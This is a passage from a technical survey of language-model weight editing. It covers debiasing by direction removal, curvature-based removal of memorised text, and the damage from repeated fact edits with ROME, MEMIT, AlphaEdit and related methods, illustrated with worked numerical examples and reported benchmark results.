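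Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, tried to avoid this loss with a version called 2DAMA, which leaves in place dimensions that carry a lot of factual gender and little stereotype. In theory, removing the stereotype does not harm factual gender if the two occupy perpendicular sets of directions and are independent of each other given the model's activations. The paper describes that independence as unlikely in a real model, and the measurements support this. In the 12 edited layers of Llama 2 13B, 2DAMA erased about 99% of the covariance with stereotype, but also 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender.

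2DAMA, the newer version, preserved more of the weight on factual gender than DAMA did, but it also removed less of the stereotype. On Llama 3 8B, DAMA cut the weight on factual gender by 73% (from 0.333 to 0.090) and the weight on stereotype by 74%, while 2DAMA cut them by 37% (to 0.209) and 47%. Much of the improvement on this model therefore came from a weaker edit. 2DAMA's trade-off was better on Llama 2 13B, where it cut the weight on factual gender by 36% and the weight on stereotype by 51%, compared with 50% and 59% for DAMA.

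### Errors in the direction

An estimated direction is never exactly right, because it comes from a limited set of prompts that may differ in more ways than intended. If the prompts that show the behaviour are also longer than the others, the estimate will include part of the model's representation of length.

In the four-column example, suppose we remove (0.8, 0.6, 0) instead of the true direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), an error of about 16°. The first neuron still writes 0.39 along the true direction, down from 5, so some of the behaviour survives. The second neuron, which the exact edit left alone, changes from (0.8, −0.6, 2) to about (0.58, −0.77, 2). This damages an unrelated neuron and also makes it influence the behaviour, because it now writes −0.27 along the true direction, where it used to write nothing.

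Choosing the right layers doesn't make up for a poor estimate of the direction. In Bolla and colleagues' tests on the 70-million-parameter Pythia, one estimation method identified the damaged layers but restored none of the lost ability.

### Edits to several layers

Removing d from one matrix doesn't stop other matrices from writing along it, so edits meant to suppress a behaviour often cover several layers. The direct losses then add up, because the residual stream is a sum of all the layers' outputs. If nine edited layers had each written 0.5 along d for something unrelated to the behaviour, the stream would lose 4.5 along d.

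Removing d also causes indirect loss. An edited matrix preserves the part of its output at right angles to d only if its input stays the same. Once an edit to an early layer changes the residual stream, neurons in later layers receive different inputs and may respond differently in any direction, so the guarantee for one matrix doesn't extend to the whole model.

This may explain a difference in the 2025 results. After DAMA edits to nine layers, the two ARC scores of Llama 2 7B hardly changed (70.2% to 69.8% and 42.5% to 42.8%), while those of Llama 3 8B fell from 67.1% to 64.6% and from 39.9% to 38.1%. *Dual Debiasing* suggests that nine layers may have been too many for Llama 3.

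### Does removal cost much in practice?

Removing a direction from a whole matrix often does no obvious damage to a model's scores on broad exams. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) removed one behavioural direction from six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and each model's MMLU accuracy stayed within 2.1% of its original value. The same was true when they removed a random direction instead.

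This is roughly what we would expect from the arithmetic of a 4,096-dimensional stream. But even much larger removals can leave MMLU nearly unchanged. DAMA deleted 256 directions in each of nine layers of LLaMA 7B, and MMLU went from 30.3% to 30.8%. That result is weak evidence by itself, because the score was already close to the 25% expected from guessing and had little room to fall. The 30-billion-parameter model started at 55.7%, so a loss would have been visible, and it scored 56.1% after the edit. Yet its weight on factual gender halved, from 0.343 to 0.172. Few MMLU questions depend on knowing that a king is a "he", so the benchmark was unlikely to detect this loss.

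Scores did fall on narrower tests. On WinoBias, which tests whether a model can identify which of two people a pronoun refers to, the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy dropped from 71.0% to 63.7%. Part of this drop was intended, because half of the sentences fit a gender stereotype and a model can get those right by relying on it. The reported averages and gaps imply that accuracy fell from about 89% to 77% on those sentences, and from about 53% to 50% on the ones that contradict the stereotype. The first drop mostly reflects the loss of a shortcut. The second is small but harder to attribute to reduced bias, since a less biased model should do better on sentences that contradict the stereotype.

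The results also vary with model size, in no clear pattern. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 26.1 to 28.9 in the smallest model and fell from 20.5 to 19.6 in the 30-billion-parameter one. The largest model, with 65 billion parameters, lost 6.2 points on the easier ARC questions, while the smallest lost 0.8. So the loss from these edits isn't always negligible, even on general tests.

### Removing memorised text by curvature

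Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed a much larger part of the weights and measured the effects on many more tasks. They wanted to stop OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data, from reciting passages it had memorised word for word.

Merullo and colleagues decide which parts of a matrix to remove using the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the model's prediction error rises when the weights move away from their trained values. A memorised passage depends sharply on the weights that reproduce it. But different passages depend on different combinations of weights, so each combination has very low curvature when averaged over a large sample of text. Combinations that the model uses for many kinds of text keep a high average curvature. The method keeps the parts of the matrix with high average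 curvature and deletes the rest.

To do this, they write the matrix as a sum of rank-one components:

W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ

The vectors v_j are perpendicular input directions, calculated from the activations that enter the matrix. The u_i are perpendicular output directions, calculated from the gradients (the rates at which the loss changes with each output coordinate). C_ij is the weight of the component that combines u_i and v_j. The eigenvalue λ_i measures how strongly the gradients vary along u_i, μ_j measures how strongly the activations vary along v_j, and the product λ_iμ_j approximates the component's curvature. The edit keeps the components with the largest products, enough to make up 60% of the sum of all the products, and sets C_ij to zero for the rest.

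This edit can delete most of the components. With λ = (4, 1) and μ = (3, 1), the four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1. The largest is already 60% of the total of 20, so the edit would delete the other three. Direction removal deletes an output direction for every input, whereas this edit can delete the combination of u₁ with v₂ and keep that of u₁ with v₁.

Merullo and colleagues edited the two input matrices of the MLPs in layers 23, 24 and 25. The share of memorised training passages that the model recited exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. For a separate set of historical quotations, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The edit harmed the model's other abilities to very different degrees.

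| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text (the target) | 3–16% |

The trivia benchmark TriviaQA shows that the edit damaged recall more than reading. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 64.8% when the model had to answer from memory, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page. Rare facts suffered most. The model's accuracy in naming companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to its starting point, while its accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points. (The ranking from rare to common is approximate, because it comes from an earlier model with different training data.)

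After the edit, the model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. On one word problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model repeated the original's reasoning word for word up to the correct expression, 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the sum as 220 instead of 260. On logic problems that combine "and", "or" and "not", its accuracy rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

Merullo and colleagues partly traced these losses to the deleted components. Before the edit, they measured how strongly activations from several tasks engaged the low-curvature parts of the three layers. Simple arithmetic engaged them more than ordinary text did, and science questions that included the relevant fact engaged them much less than memorised passages did. The order of the tasks on this measure closely matched the order of their losses. A component can therefore be unimportant for average text but essential for adding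 numbers or recalling an obscure name. It is unclear why arithmetic depends on such components. The model may have memorised individual sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use.

The loss varied by subject, which an average alone would not show. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 14 subject areas, the mean score fell by 2.6 points, from 29.9% to 27.3%. Mathematics fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while computer science stayed at about 26%.

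Perplexity was no better as a guide. It rose from 19.0 to 22.8 after the curvature edit, and to 23.6 after an edit with Balanced Subnet, an earlier method that learns which individual weights to switch off. Despite the slightly higher perplexity, the model edited with Balanced Subnet scored 61.0% on GSM8K and 76.6% on TriviaQA, compared with 44.7% and 64.8% after the curvature edit. But Balanced Subnet achieved less of the intended change, since the model still recited 60.0% of the historical quotations exactly.

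## Why do repeated fact edits wear a model down?

Removing a direction from a matrix is usually a one-time edit, but facts keep changing, so anyone who corrects them by editing weights has to add updates to the same few matrices again and again. A single ROME edit lowers GPT-2 XL's locality on CounterFact by less than three points, but several hundred can leave a model unable to do any task. The damage starts with how ROME and MEMIT calculate each update.

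### How ROME and MEMIT write a fact

In the earlier edit that makes Apple the developer of Chrome, the key k is the vector of neuron activations at the last token of the name ("rome"). According to Park and colleagues, the editor runs the name through the model after several different openings and averages these activations.

Next comes the value. The editor adds a vector δ to the residual stream at the same token and adjusts it by gradient descent to minimise

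−log p("Apple" | "Chrome was developed by", with h + δ in place of h) + penalty

where h is the original stream. The first term falls as "Apple" becomes more probable. The penalty discourages a δ that fits the new fact so closely that it corrupts other knowledge. ROME changes one layer. MEMIT changes several, so it optimises δ at the last of them and divides the change among the layers.

The last step is to find weights that turn the key into the new value. Put the keys of all the facts in a batch into the columns of K₁ and their new values into the columns of V₁. K₀ again holds sampled keys that stand for existing knowledge, and V₀ = WK₀ holds their present values. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, give the usual objective, which is to choose the ΔW that minimises

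‖(W + ΔW)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + ΔW)K₀ − V₀‖²

The first term is the failure of the edit, and the second is the change in the kept outputs, which simplifies to ‖ΔW K₀‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

ΔW(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ

and therefore

ΔW = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The rank of this update can't exceed the number of facts in the batch. MEMIT uses this kind of compromise between the two terms. ROME edits one fact at a time and requires the new value to come out exactly. Its solution is the formula given earlier, ΔW = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with C = K₀K₀ᵀ and

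Λ = (v* − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Multiplying ΔW by k then gives v* − Wk, as required.

### Interference between keys

For a matrix with two inputs and one output, an update is a row of two numbers. Suppose we want to keep the output for the key (1, 0) and raise the output for the key (0.6, 0.8) by 1. The smallest update that makes this increase is (0.6, 0.8), because 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. But it also shifts the first key's output by 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. If all keys have length 1, the smallest update shifts another key's output by the wanted change times the cosine of the angle between the two keys, so the output stays the same only for keys at right angles to the edited one.

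The penalty on sampled keys lets ROME and MEMIT improve on the smallest update. If (1, 0) were the only key to keep, the update (0, 1.25) would complete the edit without changing the output for that key. Real samples contain keys in many directions, so an update can rarely leave all their outputs unchanged. Suppose the sample contains (1, 0) nine times and (0, 1) once.

| Update | Shift at (1, 0) | Shift at (0, 1) | Change at the edited key |
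|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| ROME's formula, (0.10, 1.18) | 0.10 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| MEMIT's formula, (0.04, 0.48) | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

ROME's formula protects the common key but does more harm to the rare one. MEMIT's formula disturbs both keys less, but makes only 40% of the intended change in this small example. If large models behave the same way, knowledge that rarely appears in the sample gets the least protection.

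Edits also interfere with each other. Suppose all outputs start at 0 and we apply the smallest update that gives the first fact its output of 1, which is (0.6, 0.8). A second fact has the key (0.8, 0.6) and needs an output of −1. The first edit has already moved that output to 0.96, so the second edit has to change it by −1.96, which moves the first fact's output from 1 to −0.88 and undoes the first edit. Similar keys that need different values require large weights. Here, the update that satisfies both facts is (−5, 5), which has a norm of 7.1, compared with 1 for either edit alone, and shifts the output for the kept key (1, 0) by −5.

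Both the number of separate updates and the number of facts matter. Park and colleagues made 1,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J in batches of three sizes. They counted only answers the model generated itself. Locality started at 100%.

| Facts per update | Updates | MEMIT efficacy | MEMIT locality | AlphaEdit efficacy | AlphaEdit locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 92.0 | 35.8 | 98.3 | 49.0 |
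| 10 | 100 | 75.1 | 26.1 | 99.2 | 53.1 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.9 | 48.7 |

MEMIT solves for all the facts in a batch together, but its formula doesn't account for earlier batches. Each update also starts from a model that previous updates have altered. AlphaEdit's formula includes the keys of earlier edits, which may be one reason it held steady here. It did less well on Llama-3-8B, where its locality fell from 31.0% to 16.5% as the batches shrank from 100 facts to one. On that model, MEMIT scored zero even with batches of ten.

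### Where in a text the disturbance falls

The 2D example predicts that an edit should do the most harm where a model's activations resemble the edited keys. To look for this, Park and colleagues ran news text through Llama-3-8B before and after 1,000 edits and measured how far the residual stream had moved at each token. In the passages they show, the largest shifts were mostly at the last tokens of names, such as the "OS" in "NOS" and the "ner" in "Donner".

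ROME and MEMIT take their keys from the last token of the subject, where earlier research found that models gather much of their information about the subject. Editing a fact about Chrome can therefore disturb the model's facts about unrelated people and organisations. The comparison between tokens rests on example passages. But Park and colleagues also measured the MLP outputs at that token for facts they hadn't edited, and all three methods they compared had changed those outputs.

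Keys for unrelated names overlap because the names share features, such as being proper nouns. To isolate the shared part, Park and colleagues collected keys for 10,000 subjects and found their leading directions, enough to account for 40% of the keys' total squared size on Llama-3-8B. They split each key into the part along these directions and the remainder, and measured how much of an update's effect came through the shared part.

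On neighbourhood prompts, where any effect is unwanted, the shared part alone produced a change 68% as large as the whole change for MEMIT and 81% as large for AlphaEdit, measured by squared size. On the edited prompts, the figures were 28% and 46%. The shared features therefore account for much of the damage and a smaller part of the intended effect.

Park and colleagues' method, SUIT, removes the shared part of the key before calculating the update and limits the change in the value to two directions. After 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, locality was 74.2% with SUIT and 31.0% with AlphaEdit, and efficacy was slightly higher with SUIT (99.7% against 97.3%). When Park and colleagues varied only how much of the shared part they removed, locality rose steadily as they removed more. Efficacy eventually fell, because the edit also depends on some of the removed directions. The steady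 rise in locality is good evidence that overlap between keys causes damage.

### The first measurements of lost ability

Until 2024, most papers tested edits one at a time and looked only at the edited fact and its surroundings. In January of that year, two groups independently reported wider damage. One of them, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Can Hurt General Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested Knowledge Neurons, MEND, ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-1, and later added LLaMA-2. They used facts from zsRE as edits and measured eight abilities:

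- arithmetic word problems
- inference from one sentence to another
- questions about a supplied passage with free answers
- yes-or-no questions about a passage
- choosing the next line of a dialogue
- summarising
- finding names in text
- judging sentiment

The experiments varied both the number of successive edits and the number of facts in each batch, and performance fell in both cases. The most extreme result came from Knowledge Neurons, which changes the weights of only a few neurons. After a single edit, scores on all the tasks were close to zero. The paper plots the declines as curves and doesn't list the scores. On tasks with only two possible answers, scores this far below chance mostly reflect a failure to give valid answers, so they don't measure how much knowledge was left.

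Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, later measured the decline by editing zsRE facts into LLaMA-2 7B one at a time and testing it on four kinds of task. With ROME and MEMIT, performance was fairly stable up to about 50 edits and fell noticeably on every task after 100. With MEND, it had dropped sharply after 20. Larger models generally lost more performance from the same number of edits. After 300 MEMIT edits, GPT-2 XL performed much as before, while LLaMA-2 7B and Llama-3-8B scored close to zero.

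### What builds up in the weights

Gu and colleagues tracked GPT-2 XL's weights during successive ROME edits. The "distance" below is the sum of the absolute changes to all weights in the edited matrix.

| Edits | Distance from the original | Weights changed by more than 7.7% | Weights changed by more than 17.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,079 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 27,072 | 49.2% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 52,245 | 67.4% | 46.2% |
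| 15 | 63,247 | 72.8% | 52.2% |

Fifteen edits moved the weights seven times as far as one edit did. Fifteen identical updates would have moved them 15 times as far, and 15 unrelated updates of equal size only about four times as far (the square root of 15). Edits vary in size, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the updates partly reinforce each other.

Gu and colleagues conclude that the model overfits to the edited facts and that large weight changes cause the side effects. The table shows only that the weight changes and the damage grow together. RECT, their method of discarding the relatively small changes in each update, provides better support because it preserved performance on most of the tasks better than the full update did.

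Ma and colleagues blame a more specific property, the condition number of the edited matrix. A matrix stretches inputs more in some directions than in others. The largest and smallest stretching factors are its largest and smallest singular values, and the condition number is their ratio,

κ = σ_max / σ_min

A matrix's condition number is its largest singular value divided by its smallest, so a matrix that stretches one direction by 20, its maximum, and another by 1, its minimum, has a condition number of 20. As Ma and colleagues edited LLaMA-2 7B with CounterFact facts, the condition number rose. The smallest singular value barely changed, but the largest kept rising because the accumulated update itself had a large singular value.

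| Edits | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 14.1 |
| 50 | 11.4 | 15.6 | 75.5 |
| 100 | 15.6 | 23.4 | 127.9 |
| 200 | 57.6 | 935 | 191.0 |

They explain the growth with the extreme case of one update repeated N times. The combined update's largest singular value would be N times that of the single update. Updates for different facts aren't identical, but they share enough to add up in some directions.

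A higher condition number, κ, does not necessarily mean more lost knowledge. Ma and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far a stored key would have to move for the edited matrix to return the old value, and this limit grows with κ. A higher limit allows more damage, but the actual damage can still be small. For example, raising the lower-right entry of the 2 × 2 identity matrix from 1 to 100 also raises the condition number from 1 to 100, but leaves the output for the key (1, 0) unchanged.

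They also tested a remedy called PRUNE. Where singular values of the accumulated update exceed the largest one in the original matrix, PRUNE replaces the excess with a logarithm so that it grows much more slowly. After 100 MEMIT edits to LLaMA-2 7B, performance on the four tasks stayed close to the original with PRUNE but fell to nearly zero without it. With MEND, PRUNE only postponed the loss from about 10 edits to about 20.

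In a test where ROME changed the definitions of concepts, PRUNE raised efficacy after 100 edits from 28.3% to 46.2%, locality from 5.7% to 64.1%, and accuracy on open-domain questions from 0.8% to 21.5%. Because efficacy also rose, PRUNE doesn't seem to work simply by weakening the edits. The results show that the oversized parts of the accumulated update cause harm, but it is still unclear whether they do so through the condition number. Shrinking those parts also reduces the norm of the update, which could explain the benefit equally well.

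Liu and colleagues propose another quantity, the evenness with which a matrix's weight vectors point in different directions. They call these vectors neurons, but in the matrix that they edit, each one is a row, which holds the weights for one output coordinate. They scale each row to length 1, giving ŵ_i, and calculate the "hyperspherical energy", the sum over all pairs of

‖ŵ_i − ŵ_j‖^(−s), with s > 0

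The energy is low when the rows spread evenly over a sphere and high when they bunch together. With s = 2, two rows at right angles contribute 0.5, and two rows 10° apart contribute about 33.

In one experiment, researchers made 5,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, using six methods. Most methods collapsed well before 3,000 edits, and sharp changes in energy accompanied the drops in performance. AlphaEdit lasted longest and best preserved the spread of the weight rows.

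These results show a correlation. Liu and colleagues also prove that a large change in energy implies some minimum change in the outputs for existing keys. But their theorem assumes small updates, and the updates at the point of collapse are large. It also assumes that the keys are at right angles, which rules out the overlap that makes edits interfere. Even where the theorem holds, the same weight change could cause both the bunching and the lost knowledge.

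SPHERE, which they built on this idea, reduces the part of each update that lies along the main directions of the original weights. After 15,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, efficacy was 52.9% with SPHERE and 4.4% with AlphaEdit alone. Liu and colleagues report that the SPHERE model also kept its original performance on four general tasks. Yet its accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 18.1% before editing to 5.0%, a loss of nearly three-quarters of the nearby knowledge that this test could detect. Because the projection changes both the update and the spread of the rows, SPHERE's success doesn't show which of the two matters.

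### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

In another January 2024 paper, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli tested their models often enough to see when the damage happened. They drew four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact facts, with no subject repeated, and applied each set to GPT-J and GPT-2 XL one fact at a time. About every ten edits, they checked the earlier edits and ran four classification tasks with 200 examples each.

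ROME damaged the model in two phases. At first, nearly every new edit succeeded, but locality fell steadily, the model gradually forgot earlier edits, and its scores on the four tasks slipped. Then, somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, depending on the set, the model suddenly forgot nearly all the earlier edits and failed the classification tasks, and new edits began to fail. Constrained fine-tuning caused only a gradual decline, but it made the model forget earlier edits much faster than ROME did in its first phase.

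The sudden drop coincided with a jump in the distance between the edited layer and its original weights. Gupta and colleagues traced each jump to a particular fact. When they made that fact the first edit to a fresh model, the model still broke, so the collapse didn't depend on the earlier edits. On average, these "disabling edits" moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. Testing one edit sooner would have shown a damaged but working model.

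*Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced disabling edits to ROME's original code, two months after Gupta and colleagues had called them a fundamental limitation of the method. With the corrected version, r-ROME, the updates to GPT-J were orders of magnitude smaller and grew smoothly, and the model kept its general abilities through 5,000 successive edits. Studies that used the original code may therefore overstate how quickly ROME itself damages a model.

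MEMIT's collapse had a different cause. On GPT-J, its gradual phase lasted for about 1,400 edits, after which the distance from the original weights began to spike and the model forgot its earlier edits. When Gupta and colleagues applied the edit that had triggered the collapse to an unedited model, the model did not collapse, so the edit was harmful only because of what the previous ones had done to the weights. They suggest that MEMIT is more robust to single edits because it spreads each change over several layers.

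Some abilities can also disappear well before the general collapse. When edited with MEMIT, GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before it broke down, while GPT-J kept its scores on all four tasks until close to the end.

The number of edits a model can take doesn't carry over reliably from one study to another. In Park and colleagues' experiment, 1,000 single MEMIT edits reduced GPT-J's efficacy and locality to zero, although the model had survived about 1,400 in the earlier study. The two studies used different samples of facts and scoring rules, and their MEMIT settings may also have differed.

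## Can projecting the update protect existing knowledge?

MEMIT only discourages changes to the outputs for kept keys, so each edit can lose a little existing knowledge to store the new fact. AlphaEdit is designed to prevent such changes. It finds the input directions that the kept keys don't use and restricts the update to them. If this worked perfectly, thousands of edits would disturb the kept outputs no more than one edit does.

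### How AlphaEdit works

*AlphaEdit* describes four steps.

1. **Sample the knowledge to keep.** The editor runs about 100,000 facts from Wikipedia through the model and stores their keys as the columns of K₀.
2. **Decompose K₀K₀ᵀ.** This square matrix has one row and one column per neuron, however many keys the sample contains. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular input directions. The eigenvalue of each is the sum of the squared components of all the kept keys along that direction.
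3. **Build the projector.** The editor discards every eigenvector with an eigenvalue above 10⁻², puts the others into the columns of a matrix Û, and calculates P = ÛÛᵀ.
4. **Solve for the update.** The editor adds ΔP to W, choosing the Δ that minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP K_p‖² + ‖ΔP‖²

The first term is the error on the new facts, as in MEMIT's objective. In the second, K_p holds the keys of earlier edits, so this term discourages changes to facts that the editor has already inserted. The third keeps the update small. With R = V₁ − WK₁, the solution is

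ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

There is no term for K₀, because the projection is supposed to make one unnecessary. P depends only on the kept keys, so the editor can calculate it once and reuse it for every edit.

The guarantee follows from step 2. If a direction's eigenvalue is exactly zero, every kept key has a component of zero along it. If all the columns of Û have this property, then ÛᵀK₀ = 0, so PK₀ = 0 and

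(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + Δ(PK₀) = WK₀

This holds for any Δ, however large. The projection also protects any key that is a weighted sum of the sampled ones, but not a key with a component outside their span.

### An approximate null space

In the earlier two-dimensional case, the one kept key is (1, 0). K₀K₀ᵀ has an eigenvalue of 1 along (1, 0) and 0 along (0, 1), so P sets the first coordinate to zero and every update has the form (0, a). The output for the edited key (0.6, 0.8) should rise by 1. If we ignore the size penalty for now, the update is again (0, 1.25), which does not change the output for (1, 0).

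The edited key (0.96, 0.28) is much closer to the kept key (1, 0). Projection leaves only the edited key's second coordinate, so the update has to be (0, 3.57), nearly three times as large. It still has no effect on the kept key.

Real keys are never this neatly aligned. Suppose the kept keys are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Then K₀K₀ᵀ, averaged over the two keys, has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01. Neither is zero, so a method that required exact zeros would leave no direction to edit in. A cut-off of 10⁻² treats the second eigenvalue as zero and gives the same P as before, but PK₀ is no longer zero.

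| Edited key | Projected update | Shift at (1, 0) | Shift at (1, 0.1) | Shift at (1, 0.1) with the smallest unprojected update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.25) | 0 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| (0.96, 0.28) | (0, 3.57) | 0 | 0.36 | 0.99 |

The projection still prevents most of the damage in this example. But the error grows with the size of the update, and each further edit can add to the error. The update is largest when the new fact resembles the kept ones.

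*BetaEdit* calls this error knowledge leakage and defines it as

‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖

where Δ is the whole accumulated update. (The paper abbreviates it to KL, but it has nothing to do with KL divergence.) Since WK₀ = V₀, the leakage is just ‖ΔK₀‖, and we can write its square as

‖ΔK₀‖² = Σ λᵢ‖Δuᵢ‖²

where uᵢ are the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ and λᵢ their eigenvalues. AlphaEdit's cut-off keeps λᵢ small in every direction that the update may use. It doesn't limit ‖Δuᵢ‖, and there are thousands of such directions. In real models K₀K₀ᵀ usually has no zero eigenvalues at all, so every edit leaks a little.

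Over 2,000 successive CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit's leakage grew throughout, with or without the K_p term, and was often higher than MEMIT's. This can happen because MEMIT penalises changes to the kept outputs in every direction, while AlphaEdit drops that penalty and, within the directions it allows, has only a general limit on the update's size. However, leakage measures changes in one matrix's outputs, not the number of facts lost.

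### Putting the penalty back

*BetaEdit* proposes restoring the penalty on ‖ΔP K₀‖² and also projecting updates away from the keys of earlier edits, recalculating P every 1,000 edits. The tests applied CounterFact edits one at a time and counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's top prediction. All three methods below included the K_p term.

| Efficacy (%) | Llama-3-8B, 5,000 edits | Llama-3-8B, 10,000 edits | GPT-J, 5,000 edits | GPT-J, 10,000 edits |
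|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 87.1 | 0.0 | 74.5 | 27.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.9 | 82.6 |
| BetaEdit | 89.0 | 73.2 | 96.6 | 86.0 |

AlphaEdit failed before MEMIT on Llama-3 but lasted longer on GPT-J, so neither method is safer in general. The restored penalty mattered only on Llama-3. Without it, efficacy after 5,000 edits fell from 89.0% to zero, and the MMLU score fell from 59.0 to 10.0, about what a model would get by always choosing the same answer letter. (The score is macro-F1, averaged over the answer letters.) On GPT-J, removing the penalty lowered efficacy by less than one point.

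BetaEdit didn't preserve everything either. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3, the model's accuracy on neighbouring facts had fallen by more than half, from 21.8% to 10.2%, while its MMLU score had barely changed and was still 57.4.

Protecting earlier edits also protected other knowledge. In one comparison on Llama-3, 2,000 single edits without the K_p term, which protects earlier edits, reduced efficacy to zero and MMLU to 10.0. With the term, efficacy was 95.6% and MMLU was 59.8. *BetaEdit* offers a proof that this term makes the accumulated update smaller, because each new update avoids directions that earlier ones have used. The proof assumes that updates never oppose one another, which is reasonable when every edit concerns a different subject.

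A stronger general restraint didn't work as well. Doubling the weight of MEMIT's K₀ penalty or replacing the earlier edits' keys with random ones reduced the accumulated change somewhat, but also made the edits less successful.

The benefit also depends on which token the key comes from. Efficacy on Llama-3 was 54.7% after only 300 edits when the key came from the last token of the prompt, compared with 96.8% when it came from the subject. The last token is often a common word such as "is", so keys from different prompts overlap heavily.

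### Projection, penalty or threshold

AlphaEdit combines a projection with two penalties, so its results alone can't show which part preserves knowledge. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the parts separately, using about 1,000 edits in batches of 100.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, only a few dozen of the thousands of directions had eigenvalues above the cut-off, so the projector P was almost the identity matrix and left most updates nearly unchanged. This fits the finding about leakage, because the method treats almost the whole space as free even though the eigenvalues there are small rather than zero.

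Yang and colleagues next switched the projector off. The curves for efficacy, generality and locality almost overlapped with those of the full method over most of the range of penalty strengths. They conclude that the projection contributes little, but their tables suggest a somewhat larger role. One control for their own method amounts to AlphaEdit without the projector, and they also ran full AlphaEdit with the same penalty weight λ on ‖ΔP‖².

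| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CounterFact | Efficacy | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, λ = 1 (its usual setting) | 99.8 | 90.2 | 73.3 |
| AlphaEdit, λ = 0.001 | 99.9 | 90.8 | 75.0 |
| No projector, λ = 0.001 | 99.9 | 91.0 | 72.2 |
| FisherEdit, λ = 0.001 | 99.9 | 90.9 | 75.7 |

If nothing else differed between the second and third rows, the projector raised locality by 2.7 points. Each result comes from a single run, but when Yang and colleagues repeated AlphaEdit with three random edit orders, the standard deviation of its locality was only 0.3, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap.

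The penalty has a much larger effect, but mainly as a safeguard against instability. At λ = 10⁻⁵, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, and performance collapsed. At 10⁻⁴ they still had large spikes, and from 10⁻³ upwards they stayed bounded. Beyond that point the exact value mattered little. Between λ = 0.001 and λ = 1, the average of the three scores varied by 0.8 points on Llama-3, 0.4 on Olmo-3 and 1.6 on Qwen2.5. (The paper gives 0.81 as the maximum, which its own Qwen figures contradict.)

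In the two-dimensional example, a penalty weight of 0.1 shrinks the update for the edited key (0.96, 0.28) from (0, 3.57) to (0, 1.57). The shift at (1, 0.1) falls from 0.36 to 0.16, but the edit now makes only 44% of the intended change.

Lowering the eigenvalue threshold makes the projection stricter. When Yang and colleagues lowered it, locality rose, but efficacy and generality dropped sharply because the directions that the preserved keys use also carry part of the new fact. This overlap means that no threshold fully separates the preserved keys from the new fact.

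All of these variants kept the term for earlier edits, so the ablations don't show that a size penalty alone is enough. They also don't cover the several thousand single edits at which *BetaEdit* found failures.

FisherEdit, the replacement that Yang and colleagues propose, drops the projector and makes the penalty different for each weight:

λ Σ F_ij Δ_ij²

F_ij is the average squared gradient of the model's loss with respect to that weight, estimated from 1,000 MMLU questions. Changes to weights that strongly affect predictions are therefore penalized more. In the single run above, locality was 2.4 points higher than with standard AlphaEdit. Over the three random orders, locality was almost the same (73.9% against 73.8%), but generality was still 2.5 points higher.

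Neither AlphaEdit nor FisherEdit preserves other facts about the edited subject well, because those facts have nearly the same keys as the edited fact. On Olmo-3-7B, AlphaEdit's locality was 72.8% for CounterFact's neighbouring subjects but only 33.4% on RippleEdits, which tests other attributes of the edited subject. FisherEdit reached 42.3% on RippleEdits.

### Other models and more edits

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reran AlphaEdit's published code. After 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, efficacy, generality and locality were within about one point of the published figures on all three models from the original paper.

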